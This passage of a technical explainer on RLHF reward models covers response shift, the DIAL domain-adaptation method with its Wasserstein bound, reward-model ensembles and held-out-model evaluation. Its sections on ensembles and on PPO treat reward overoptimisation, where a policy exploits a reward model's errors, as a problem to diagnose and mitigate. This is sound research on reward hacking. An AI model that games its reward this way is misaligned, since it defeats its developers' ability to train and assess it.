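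This is reasonable evidence that semantic overlap is part of the cause. The effect on a similar response is direct, and the drop in the winners appears only when many pairs act together. But the experiment doesn't vary the similarity of the responses while keeping the rest of the dataset fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from semantic overlap.

Shared wording probably matters as well. In the agreement test, implicit reward models learned to prefer some responses but ranked their paraphrases the wrong way round. If learning had spread by meaning alone, the paraphrases would have risen too. The analysis by Razin and colleagues suggests that when two responses have similar representations but use different tokens at the same point, raising the probability of one token can lower the probability of the other. Raising the probability of one response may therefore raise or lower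 that of a similar response, depending on how many words they share.

A drop in the probability of the preferred responses is harmful if that probability moves to bad responses, but not in itself. A developer can check for this by sampling from the trained policy. A KL penalty on fresh samples, as in HyPO, limits how far the probability can move.

### Adapting the reward model without new labels

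Fresh labels are the most direct remedy for response shift, but they are expensive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, which needs only unlabelled responses from the new distribution. Unlike OCRM, which reweights the old pairs, DIAL changes how the reward model represents the text.

DIAL adds a second output, the critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to give labelled and unlabelled responses different scores, and the size of the difference estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations. This distance measures how far one set would have to move to match the other, and unlike a probability ratio, it is still meaningful when the sets don't overlap. Training then adjusts the network's representations to reduce the distance while still fitting the labelled pairs. If the two sets become indistinguishable,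 whatever separates preferred from rejected responses in the labelled set may also separate them in the unlabelled set.

Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound. If a reward model's score changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

$$\text{error on new responses}\ \le\ \text{error on labelled responses}+\frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and the error is the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice. The theorem states no condition on the true preferences, but it needs one. Suppose people prefer a response at position 1 to one at position 0, but prefer one at 0.01 to one at 1.01. The old and new responses are only 0.01 apart, yet a smooth reward model that is right about the old pair is wrong about the new one. The paper's own discussion of limitations describes a similar failure, in which the network matches the wrong groups with each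 other and transfers a false rule.

The researchers tested DIAL during reinforcement learning on prompts that look harmful, where the right response is sometimes to help and sometimes to refuse. After each PPO epoch, they sampled unlabelled responses from the latest policy and adapted the reward model to them. Averaged over three seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but choosing between helping and refusing is much simpler than judging open-ended quality, and the researchers didn't compare DIAL with putting the same effort into collecting a few new labels.

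Other tests of DIAL involve larger changes of domain. For Gemma-2B trained on English pairs and tested on translated pairs in three languages, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. For Gemma-2B trained on fragments of student essays and tested on whole essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, but a reward model trained with labels for whole essays reached 0.86. DIAL provides part of the improvement that labels for the new text would, and a smaller part when that text is very different from the training text.

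### What ensembles can catch

An ensemble combines several reward models so that the policy can't exploit the errors of a single one. The score can be the average of the members' scores or, more cautiously, the lowest. A variant that needs less compute averages the members' parameters into one network. Wolf and colleagues tried all three, using the reward models from successive rounds as members, and none completely removed overoptimisation. They describe ensembles combined with cautious optimisation as promising, but note that plain averaging had brought only limited gains in earlier work.

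Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models works when the models make different mistakes. If each of three models independently has a 10% chance of overrating some response, all three do so only once in a thousand cases. But if none of their training pairs reveals anything about that response, and all three started from the same pretrained model, they may well share the mistake, in which case the chance that all three overrate it stays near 10%. The clearest examples are traits that cancel within pairs because both responses share them. An ensemble trained on one model's outputs can agree completely about a style that never varied within its training pairs.

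### Holding out whole models

The usual test of a reward model sets aside a random tenth of the pairs. Those pairs come from the same models as the rest, so the test measures how well the reward model has learned from μ and is weak evidence of its accuracy on other responses. To test for response shift, a developer can hold out every response from one source model, fit the reward model without them, and measure its accuracy on pairs in which both responses come from the held-out model. Repeating this for each source model shows whether accuracy drops for only one of them or for all.

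Both responses in each test pair should come from the held-out model, because style alone is often enough to rank responses from two different models. The comparison set should use pairs from models seen in training, on the same prompts, and those prompts should not appear in training. Otherwise, the prompts could cause a drop in accuracy. Closely related models should be held out together, since models trained on the same dialogues can be nearly indistinguishable.

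The test needs many labels. If accuracy is about 75% and each set has 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is about 1.9 points. A drop of three points, the average gap that Lin and colleagues found between the two kinds of reward model, would not be clearly distinguishable from noise. With 4,000 pairs in each set, the standard error is about 1.0 point.

Passing such a test is not enough for reinforcement learning. The Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* did well on responses from many different models but still trained poor policies, because PPO pushes the policy toward responses the reward model overrates. The most relevant source to hold out is therefore the policy being trained. A developer can sample pairs from several checkpoints, have people label a few hundred from each, and stop training when the reward model's accuracy on these pairs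 starts to fall.
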